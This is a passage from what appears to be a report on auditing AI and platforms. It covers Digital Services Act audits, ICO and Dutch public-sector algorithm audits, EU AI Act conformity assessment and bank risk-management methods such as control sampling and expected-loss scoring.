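Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to judge platforms against the Act, not against a company's reading of it. He is right about the purpose of the audit, but the Commission's rules are partly responsible when auditors rely on the company's reading, because under them, auditors must base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", so a company that sets itself an easy target can still pass.

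### What auditors tested in recommender systems

A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Platforms must explain the main factors it uses and let users switch between options where there are several. The largest services must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The risk assessment under Article 34 must cover the system's effects.

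*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors had checked some of these duties in four first-round reports totalling about 180 pages. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok. The study covered user control over recommendations, advertising based on profiling minors, and advertising that targets people using sensitive data such as their health or political opinions. Two researchers read every report independently. The team then recorded the evidence, methods, limitations and conclusions for each platform and provision, and looked for patterns.

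The auditors tested the same duty in different ways. On YouTube, EY changed the recommendation settings and compared the results before and after. In two almost identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY said it had checked that users could find and change the setting. KPMG considered whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period, but said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

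EY's test of YouTube examined the recommendations themselves, which was better than only checking that a setting existed. But EY did not say how much the recommendations changed, and a comparison on one day cannot establish that the setting worked for nine months. KPMG asked a harder question about TikTok and reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues suspect that auditors who admit the limits of their evidence give worse marks than those who make unsupported claims. Their worry is reasonable, but a negative conclusion for only one platform does not establish a pattern.

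The checks on advertising were also uneven. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" YouTube's method of telling children from adults, but gave no accuracy figure and did not describe its test. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the age users stated, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. To check that advertisers did not use sensitive data to target people, the auditors relied on YouTube's list of permitted targeting options, Meta's contracts making advertisers responsible, and TikTok's filter for forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal an advertiser who reached the same people through apparently harmless information, such as an interest in a particular magazine.

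The study covers only part of the first round of audits. It describes its four reports as the complete set for major social media platforms, but Holznagel counts eight such platforms, including X, whose auditor took a more critical approach. The study also uses only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Still, the published reports give so little detail that an outsider often cannot tell what evidence supports a positive conclusion.

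Solarova and colleagues recommend creating simulated users and recording what a platform shows them. They cite earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of the feature would have missed this. Simple tests can help too. Non-profit groups complained that Facebook and Instagram users who chose a feed without profiling could not make that choice permanent, but EY's reports did not mention the problem.

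The auditors warn that their reports have limits. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and observes that auditors who suspect an algorithm does not work properly have a reason to test it. EY still reached conclusions on specific duties, such as whether YouTube described its recommender system correctly, but a positive conclusion on that duty does not mean that the system is safe.

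In 2024, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the recommender provisions were negative, depending on the provision, but in the second round, in 2025, none were. Auditors still complained that many platforms said too little about how much weight each factor carries in recommendations. The figures show better disclosure and better settings, but they don't measure whether people's feeds became less harmful.

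### Why nearly every platform fails overall

In the first round of audits, Wikipedia was the only one of the 19 services without a negative conclusion on any obligation. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted the other 18 overall opinions as negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) states more precisely that the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram either issued an overall disclaimer, which means they declined to give an opinion, or gave no overall opinion.

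In 2025, 23 services published audits. The overall opinion was negative for 19 of them, positive for the pornography site Stripchat and positive with comments for Snapchat. Facebook and Instagram again received no overall opinion. Wikipedia, which previously had no negative conclusions, had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. Temu and XNXX had not published audits by December 2025.

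Yet auditors find that platforms meet most of their individual obligations. By KPMG's count, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments.

The overall opinions stay negative mainly because failing a single obligation is enough to make them negative. Google's management listed 65 obligations that applied to YouTube in 2024. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 65 obligations, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94⁶⁵, or about 2%. The true chance of passing them all is higher because real failures tend to cluster. A company with poor records, for example, will fail several obligations at once. Even so, a platform can improve a great deal and still receive a negative opinion.

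The DSA rules also use the word "negative" for both qualified and adverse opinions, which are very different findings. EY called its opinion on YouTube "Qualified (Negative)", meaning that YouTube had complied except for the failures listed in the report. Accountants give an adverse opinion when failures are so widespread that the company as a whole has not complied. Readers therefore learn very little from an overall opinion without the list of failed obligations.

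The pass rate also has weaknesses. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100, so they evidently leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. They also count an awkward contact form as heavily as a failure to protect children. The most common failure in 2025 concerned Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on this obligation, up from 15% a year earlier.

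### Obligations under investigation and the case of X

Many of the missing conclusions concern platforms the Commission is investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations in 2024, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that both firms belong to. The reasoning is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

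Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. His objection is persuasive, because an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence available and state that the Commission may know more. Without an opinion, the audit does not assess the obligations that most need checking. AliExpress was one of four platforms whose auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk in 2024. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

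The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, examined X's duties in that area anyway, contrary to the guidance. Its report, X's *Independent Audit* (2024), was the longest of the round at about 350 pages. FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but did not give FTI that assessment. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way of reducing risk. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people, and leaving them up could also create risk.

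X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO's 86-page report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

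BDO gave a negative overall opinion even though it had not reached a negative conclusion on any single obligation. KPMG attributes this to the number of Commission investigations. BDO's opinion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's formula, under which an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

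Albert sees X's change of auditor as a sign that platforms can escape an inconvenient audit. The sequence of events supports his suspicion, but there is no direct evidence of X's motive. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so periodically to protect independence. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, so a platform that dislikes its auditor's findings can legally hire a firm that is likely to withhold judgement.

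Despite the change, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations. The investigation into X's handling of systemic risks was still open then.

### What the published reports have made possible

The audits have a reasonable defence. The European Commission presents them as an early check on compliance that informs supervision alongside other evidence. No company had audited these duties before 2024, so early rounds were bound to involve some guesswork. Many first-round failures came from missing controls or poor records, which a platform can fix once an auditor has identified them. The share of negative conclusions on the advertisement archives that platforms must keep, for example, fell from roughly 63% in 2024 to 19% in 2025.

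Because the reports are public, outsiders can also learn what platforms had not disclosed, such as Facebook's threshold of seven infringements. They can compare different auditors' methods and notice when a platform replaces an auditor that criticized it. New York has no equivalent collection of audits covering nearly every company the law applies to.

The platforms' audits covered different periods, so a ranking of platforms would be unreliable. Readers can still compare what auditors tested, or follow one platform from year to year. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* therefore went too far in saying the different periods made it impossible to compare platforms.

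It is less clear that better audit results mean lower risks. Liberties, a civil-liberties organisation, compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. An auditor can check an advertising archive against a list of required contents, and the platform can add whatever is missing, but no comparable list exists for protecting an election.

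For child safety, the Commission has begun to give auditors a benchmark that the platform did not write. In July 2025 it published non-binding guidelines that treat self-declared age as insufficient and call for age verification where content is high-risk. EY accepted users' stated ages in its audit of Meta, which an auditor would now find harder to do.

The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Some were still missing when Scott and Jahangir published their first review on 1 December, so it is too early to compare the overall results with those of earlier years. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measured their child protection against the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which Pornhub had kept as its auditor despite earlier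 criticism, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Compact also expected auditors in the third round to examine, for the first time, whether companies had kept their commitments under the EU's code on disinformation, and to apply new rules on researchers' access to platform data.

ChatGPT will be audited in a later round. The Commission has designated it as a very large search engine, and *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has 159 million users in the EU. Its additional duties apply from the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A newly designated service must obtain an audit report within a year of the start of its first audit period, so ChatGPT's should be complete by about the end of 2027. The Commission's rules already mention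 chat functions built on large language models. The auditor should begin with the company's controls and choose tests based on how strong those controls are. These tests can include trials in a simulated environment.

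## Inspections by public bodies and checks before a product is sold

Under New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act, the audited organisation hires the auditor. In other cases, the state examines AI with its own staff. Regulators inspect organisations that use personal data, and public auditors inspect the algorithms of government departments. The EU's AI Act will also require certain systems to pass a check before they go on sale, though the company that built the system will usually do the check itself.

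### How a data-protection regulator inspects

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits AI systems that use personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows it to force an audit on an organisation, but most of its audits are consensual. The ICO decides whom to approach based on complaints, reported data breaches, news stories, tips from whistleblowers and how many people a failure could hurt. Organisations can also volunteer, and the audit is free.

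The ICO's auditors agree the scope with the organisation, which can include bias, accuracy, security and human review of the system's decisions. They read policies, design documents, contracts and risk assessments in advance, then spend three to five days interviewing staff, watching how they work and, where appropriate, testing controls. The organisation draws up the interview list in consultation with the auditors. The organisation receives a draft report within about three weeks, and must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and say who will carry it out and when. The ICO publishes only a summary, and warns that such a short inspection "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

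The ICO gives each area in the scope one of four assurance ratings, from "high", meaning the auditors saw little need for improvement, to "very limited", meaning a substantial risk that the organisation is breaking the law. In 2022–23 it gave 59 ratings in its data-protection audits, most of which did not concern AI. It rated 12 areas high, 33 reasonable, 12 limited and two very limited. All four ratings for police forces were "limited".

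### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It examined the same ten areas at each company by reading documents and interviewing technical and privacy staff. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) sets out the results.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed, in some cases by copying millions of profiles from social media and job sites. One company promised in its privacy notice to keep profiles for only a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. An outsider could not have discovered this by sending test applications to the tool.

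Many of the companies tested their tools for bias, often with the four-fifths rule, but several had guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, frequently from their names. The guesses covered only broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and the companies generally could not show that they were accurate enough to reveal bias. The ICO also warned that guessing was probably unlawful without a proper legal basis. Auditors in New York had also used guessed data. If a British company relied on such data, an impact ratio above 0.8 would be weak evidence that its tool was unbiased.

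The auditors judged accuracy partly by how recruiters used the tool. One company had launched its product without a planned accuracy test, satisfied that it was "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because the tool gave only indicative grades to managers who had learned not to rely on them. It said the same standard would usually be unlawful for a tool that made hiring decisions on its own.

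The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO later checked on companies with serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had started fixing them. Most outside auditors can't expect such a good response, and the ICO's power to issue enforcement notices presumably helped. But participation was voluntary, and companies with the worst practices had good reason to decline. The case studies also don't name the companies, so job applicants can't find out which product guessed their ethnicity.

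### Good procedures and biased algorithms

A police force could earn a high rating in an ICO audit even if its facial recognition software misidentified some groups more often than others. In August 2025 the ICO published an audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, which use software to compare faces with watchlists and image databases (ICO, 2025). It found a "high level of assurance" that their procedures complied with data-protection law. Trained staff reviewed the software's matches, and officers had to justify each live deployment in advance. But the ICO said its audits concentrated on governance and the use of personal information, and did not assess the technology in detail.

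In December 2025, the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) disclosed that the regulator had only just learned of historical bias in an algorithm that police forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. Nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. This suggests that a regulator that leaves testing to others may be among the last to hear of a fault. It doesn't prove the August audit's rating wrong, because the ICO did not say that the audit had covered this algorithm.

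The ICO rated Essex Police's compliance "reasonable" for live facial recognition and "high" for searches of stored images. Its audit noted that the force was monitoring the risks of inaccuracy and bias, but did not report how accurate the software was. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* describes separate research by the University of Cambridge that measured this. Accuracy also matters most to the public. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use of the technology, against 35% for officer training.

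Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the regulator, the ICO, had completed audits of five forces by August 2026 and found that compliance was inconsistent. The ICO made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part. These included reducing bias and checking that their systems were accurate, and the forces will have to do that checking themselves.

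### Public auditors and the government's own algorithms

National audit offices examine how governments spend public money. They assess whether a policy is lawful, economical, efficient and effective, and they apply the same criteria to AI. For example, an algorithm that selects benefit claims for investigation might be lawful but still waste officials' time on honest claimants.

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court wrote some with the help of government organisations. The resulting framework, introduced in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers who is responsible for the algorithm, what it is for, whether the model and data are sound, whether the agency protects privacy, and who can change the code. Each of these areas also includes ethical questions, such as whether citizens can understand and contest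 a decision. The court also wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning with the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. The guide covers project management, then the data, the building of the model, and how well the system performs in daily use.

The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied its framework to nine algorithms and published the results in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that were in use, affected citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of misuse, and it took them from different areas of government. The auditors scored each algorithm's residual risk on points such as bias, access to the system and agreements with suppliers. An algorithm failed if the residual risk was high on even one important point, and six of the nine failed.

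| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decided whether applicants were medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matched traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked benefit payments | Passed | – |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Screened businesses applying for COVID-19 support | Failed | IT controls |
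| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awarded housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed applications for state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecast where and when crime was likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether foreign nationals had already registered | Failed | No clear agreement with its supplier |
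| National Office for Identity Data | Judged the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Could not check its supplier's algorithm, no privacy assessment |

Six of the nine organisations could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which was the most common fault. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch text by the Algemene Rekenkamer, notes that the court had been reporting weak IT management across central government for years. Weak access control matters more when the software makes decisions, since someone who can alter the code for pension applications may be able to change who gets a pension.

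The identity office had outsourced its passport-photo algorithm without a clear contract and did not know which features of a photograph the software used. It could not tell whether the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often. The police based their crime forecasts on past records. If officers had once patrolled certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the software would have directed them there again.

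The audit's criterion made it closer to a risk-management audit than to a compliance audit, even though a public body carried it out. The auditors considered the law, especially on privacy, but an algorithm could fail because of poor IT controls even if no one had shown that it broke a law. Like the ICO, the court mostly examined whether organisations had taken precautions. It did not measure bias itself, and it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms because their owners had rarely checked for it. The three algorithms that passed were technically simple, so their success is weak evidence of how agencies would manage more complex systems.

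Because the court was interested in effectiveness, it asked questions that a purely legal audit would have missed. The business-support algorithm approved low-risk applications automatically, and businesses received the money within five days. But the agency had not compared what businesses requested with what they received, so it didn't know whether it was granting and refusing the right applications. The court also considered the consequences of not using algorithms. The tax administration had stopped using a risk model for benefit claims in 2020 because it did not meet data-protection requirements, and the Dutch data-protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Stopping it was justified, but the tax administration then needed more people to check claims.

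The Netherlands Court of Audit can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm. After the audit, the minister responsible for digitisation asked the departments' own IT and privacy officers whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms that had failed, and they assured her that it was. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

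Nine algorithms are also a small share of the total. Two years later the court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% appeared in the official register. Serious faults can go unnoticed in the systems the court did not examine. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports one such case, in software that estimated whether prisoners would reoffend.

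### When nobody has a list

An auditor can't choose a sensible sample without knowing which systems exist. New York State's comptroller faced this problem in an audit of four state agencies that covered January 2019 to November 2024. The state's technology office had no inventory of the AI that agencies were using, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The state had an AI policy, but it was eight pages long, had two sentences on managing bias, and referred agencies to federal policies for details.

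None of the four agencies had regularly reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias. The prison service used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, but its contract with the vendor did not address bias that might lead staff to investigate someone unfairly. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial-recognition software from the AI policy, although the state's technology office had decided that the policy applied. The comptroller's staff could see this because they had access to internal decisions, whereas a researcher outside government would have struggled to learn of the exemption.

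The comptroller's office made three recommendations to New York City in 2023, after finding that city agencies had no consistent rules for AI. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the office found that the city had only partly carried out each one. According to Smart Cities Dive, the missing pieces included requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

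The city now has a steering committee, guidance on generative AI and the beginnings of a process for assessing risk. It also publishes a yearly list of algorithmic tools. The March 2026 edition was the longest yet, which may reflect better reporting, more AI or both, but the comptroller still considers the list incomplete. Agencies report their own tools, and the city assesses risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

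A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to analyse the city's tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. The law required the city to create it by June 2026. By September, the city had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing further about the office's work. Six people might review a few important systems thoroughly, but they could hardly monitor every tool used by the police, schools, child-welfare services and other agencies.

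### Checking a product before it goes on sale

The EU's AI Act instead requires evidence before a high-risk system reaches the market, through a check called a conformity assessment. The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the company (the "provider") must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It must also write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product.

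For recruitment software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies its quality management system, checks the documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. If it later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

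Other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and it can examine the training data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If those steps are not enough, it can ask for access to the model. For the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the notified body's certificate lasts up to four years, and the body carries out periodic audits during that time. The provider chooses the notified body, except for biometric systems meant for the police or immigration services, which a public supervisory authority assesses.

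| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition or emotion recognition, that fully follow recognised technical standards | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where no such standards exist or the provider has not fully followed them | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
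| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | As the product's own safety law requires, normally with a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the listed uses therefore need no outside assessor. If the engineers who built a system also assess it, the assessment lacks the independence that defines an audit. New York's hiring law requires testing for far less than the AI Act covers, but it requires an independent auditor. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment as a starting point on the grounds that professional certifiers know product safety better than they know the other risks of AI. This is a fair practical argument, since a certificate from someone who doesn't understand the system would give false comfort, but it becomes weaker as certifiers gain experience.

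National authorities can also check and overrule the provider's declaration. They can demand the documentation and the training data, and in some circumstances the source code. They can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. A company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signing a false declaration is therefore a real risk for a company, but only if the authorities have enough staff to investigate.

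### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for recruitment software and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published on 24 July and in force from 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, so many existing products will not need an assessment on those dates unless their makers significantly change the design.

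Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing these demands does not improve them. People who want stricter checks also have reason to be disappointed, because there will be no evidence of how well conformity assessment under the Act works until at least 2028, and job applicants in the EU must wait until December 2027 for protection that legislators had promised for 2026.

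### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The delay did not affect the European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from the companies that make them. If these are not enough to show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects that a very capable model poses a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

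The Commission can then tell the company to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines up to the same limit as for high-risk systems, including for refusing access for an evaluation. No outside auditor has comparable powers, and even government institutes that test advanced models often need the developer's agreement. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a wider role in enforcement.

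A company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model, and the Act does not schedule regular inspections, whereas the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits. The Commission must decide which models to examine, and it needs staff who can tell when a developer's documents leave something out.

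## Auditing AI as part of a company's risk management

A risk-management audit checks whether a company has accurate records of which AI systems it uses, what could go wrong with them and what precautions it takes, and whether those precautions work. The same records make up most of what a regulator receives when it asks the company for documents about an AI system. The audit aims to give managers and directors confidence that the company knows its AI risks and keeps them within limits it has accepted.

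A company's directors decide how much risk it will take in pursuit of its goals, which is called its risk appetite. Managers turn that into risk limits specific enough that a breach can be noticed. (Developers of the most capable AI models publish a different kind of limit in their frontier safety frameworks.) The auditor judges the company against the limits managers set, so a finding of "within limits" means little to a reader who doesn't know what those limits are.

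### Who owns a risk and who checks it

Suppose a bank uses AI software to decide loan applications. The lending department chose the software and benefits from it, so it is responsible for the risk and runs the everyday controls. A separate risk team oversees the lending department, tests the software and can object to its use. In-house auditors check the work of both and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a bad finding. Companies often call this arrangement the three lines.

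The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator of American banks, expects large banks to divide the work of managing risk among front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The OCC's *Appendix D to Part 30* (2023) sets out their separate roles, along with a statement of risk appetite and limits for the front-line units.

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third bank regulator, distinguishes in-house auditing from validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected and where it is unreliable. In-house auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies, and they generally don't repeat the validation work.

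The same guidance describes "effective challenge", in which the people who question a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Without that standing, a junior analyst may be right about a flaw in the loan software and still lose the argument to the head of lending. An auditor can check for standing by asking when an objection last delayed or changed a model. If nobody can remember a case, the models may all have been sound, but more likely objections have no effect.

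In-house auditors depend on the company for their salaries, and the board can ignore their report or quote only part of it, as HireVue did with an audit it commissioned.

### Listing the systems and scoring the risks

The audit begins with an inventory of AI systems. For each one, the auditor needs to know who owns it, what it is for, what data it uses and what it can do without a person's approval. The stated purpose matters because, according to the Federal Reserve's guidance, even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. For example, software that works well for car loans may work badly for mortgages.

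The inventory is also the first thing to test. Staff may have bought a tool without telling anyone, or a supplier may have added an AI feature to software the company already had. The auditor can compare the inventory with purchase records, access logs and what staff say they use. A system missing from the inventory has no owner and no controls, so finding one is often more valuable than reviewing a known system in detail.

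Next, the company rates each risk. In a framework for its bank examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests that ratings can depend on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

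Many companies score a risk by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Suppose a bank is worried that its loan software will refuse applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from others. Assuming no controls are in place, the risk team rates the likelihood 4 and the impact 5, for a score of 20.

The bank has two controls. Staff test every new version of the software for bias, and a loan officer reviews refusals close to the cut-off before the bank sends a letter. The team judges that these controls cut the likelihood to 2. The impact stays at 5 because the controls don't reduce the harm to anyone the bank still wrongly refuses. The residual score is 2 × 5 = 10, above the bank's limit of 8.

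If the impact stays at 5, the bank can get the score below 8 only by cutting the likelihood to 1. It could also reduce the harm of a wrong refusal, perhaps by having a person quickly reconsider the decision. If that lowered the impact to 4, the score would be 8, exactly on the limit. The bank could also stop using the software, or ask the board to approve an exception for a fixed period. Auditors should count those exceptions, because a company that keeps renewing them has in effect raised its limit.

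### Testing whether the controls work

The 2 is the weakest figure in this example because it rests entirely on the risk team's belief that the bias test and the officers' reviews prevent most wrongful refusals. The auditor has to check whether that belief is justified, which takes two steps.

The first step is to test the design by asking whether the control would work if everyone carried it out as written. A loan officer who sees only the software's score and has 30 seconds for each case has no basis for disagreeing with it. A bias test can also be poorly designed, for instance if it relies on guesses about ethnicity, as some tests the ICO examined did.

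If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control works in practice, typically by drawing a random sample of cases. For the loan officers' reviews, the auditor would pick borderline refusals from the past year and look for evidence that a review took place before the letter went out. The size of the sample determines how much a clean result is worth. If staff skip the review in a share *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no skipped review is about:

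(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose officers skip 5% of reviews. An auditor who samples 25 cases would miss the problem about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). An auditor who samples 60 would miss it less than 5% of the time. Neither sample would be large enough to reliably catch a failure that happens once in a thousand cases, which matters if a single failure could be disastrous.

A signature on a form shows that a review happened, but not whether it was effective. The auditor can check how often officers overrule the software. If they reviewed 2,000 refusals and changed none, either the software is extremely accurate or the officers are approving whatever it recommends. To find out which, the auditor could slip in test cases with known errors and count how many the officers catch.

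Full human review is not practical for every system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the OCC's distinction between a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone acts on it, and a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The auditor should test the second kind of control with a drill, because there are no approvals to sample. For example, an agent could attempt a forbidden payment in a test environment while the auditor times how long staff take to notice and stop it.

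Finally, the auditor rates each finding by its consequences and agrees on a remedy, an owner and a deadline with the managers responsible. In the loan example, a finding that officers skip many reviews might raise the likelihood back to 3 and the residual score to 15. At the deadline, the auditor should repeat the test instead of accepting a manager's word that the problem is fixed.

### Expected loss and the trouble with multiplied scores

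A score of 10 has no unit. The ratings only rank risks, so an impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2. On many scales it is far more than twice as bad, because each step covers losses several times larger than the one below.

The alternative is to estimate expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by what it would cost. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is common:

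| Risk | Likelihood rating and yearly chance | Impact rating and cost | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot quotes the wrong fees | 5 (80%) | 2 ($50,000) | 10 | $40,000 |
| Fraud filter blocks genuine payments | 4 (30%) | 3 ($500,000) | 12 | $150,000 |
| Payment agent sends money to criminals | 2 (3%) | 5 ($20 million) | 10 | $600,000 |

The payment agent and the chatbot have the same score, although the agent's expected loss is 15 times the chatbot's. The fraud filter has the highest score and would get attention first, even though the agent's expected loss is four times the filter's. Multiplied scores tend to understate rare, severe events, which are the events a board most needs to know about.

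A mathematical reason for this is that if every step up either scale multiplies the chance or the cost by the same factor, two risks whose ratings have the same sum have the same expected loss. A risk rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact would then have the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, but multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second.

Expected loss also helps a company decide what a control is worth, because a reduction in dollars can be compared with the control's price, while a drop in score from 10 to 5 can't. For example, if a $100,000 control cuts the payment agent's yearly chance of failure from 3% to 1%, it reduces the expected loss by $400,000 a year.

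But the method needs probabilities, and for a new AI system nobody may have good ones. An estimate of 3% for something that has never happened can be just a guess. A range better reflects the uncertainty, and the board should know if the decision would change from one end of the range to the other. Expected loss is also an average, so it can hide the risk of a disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million, but only the $1 billion loss might bankrupt the company.

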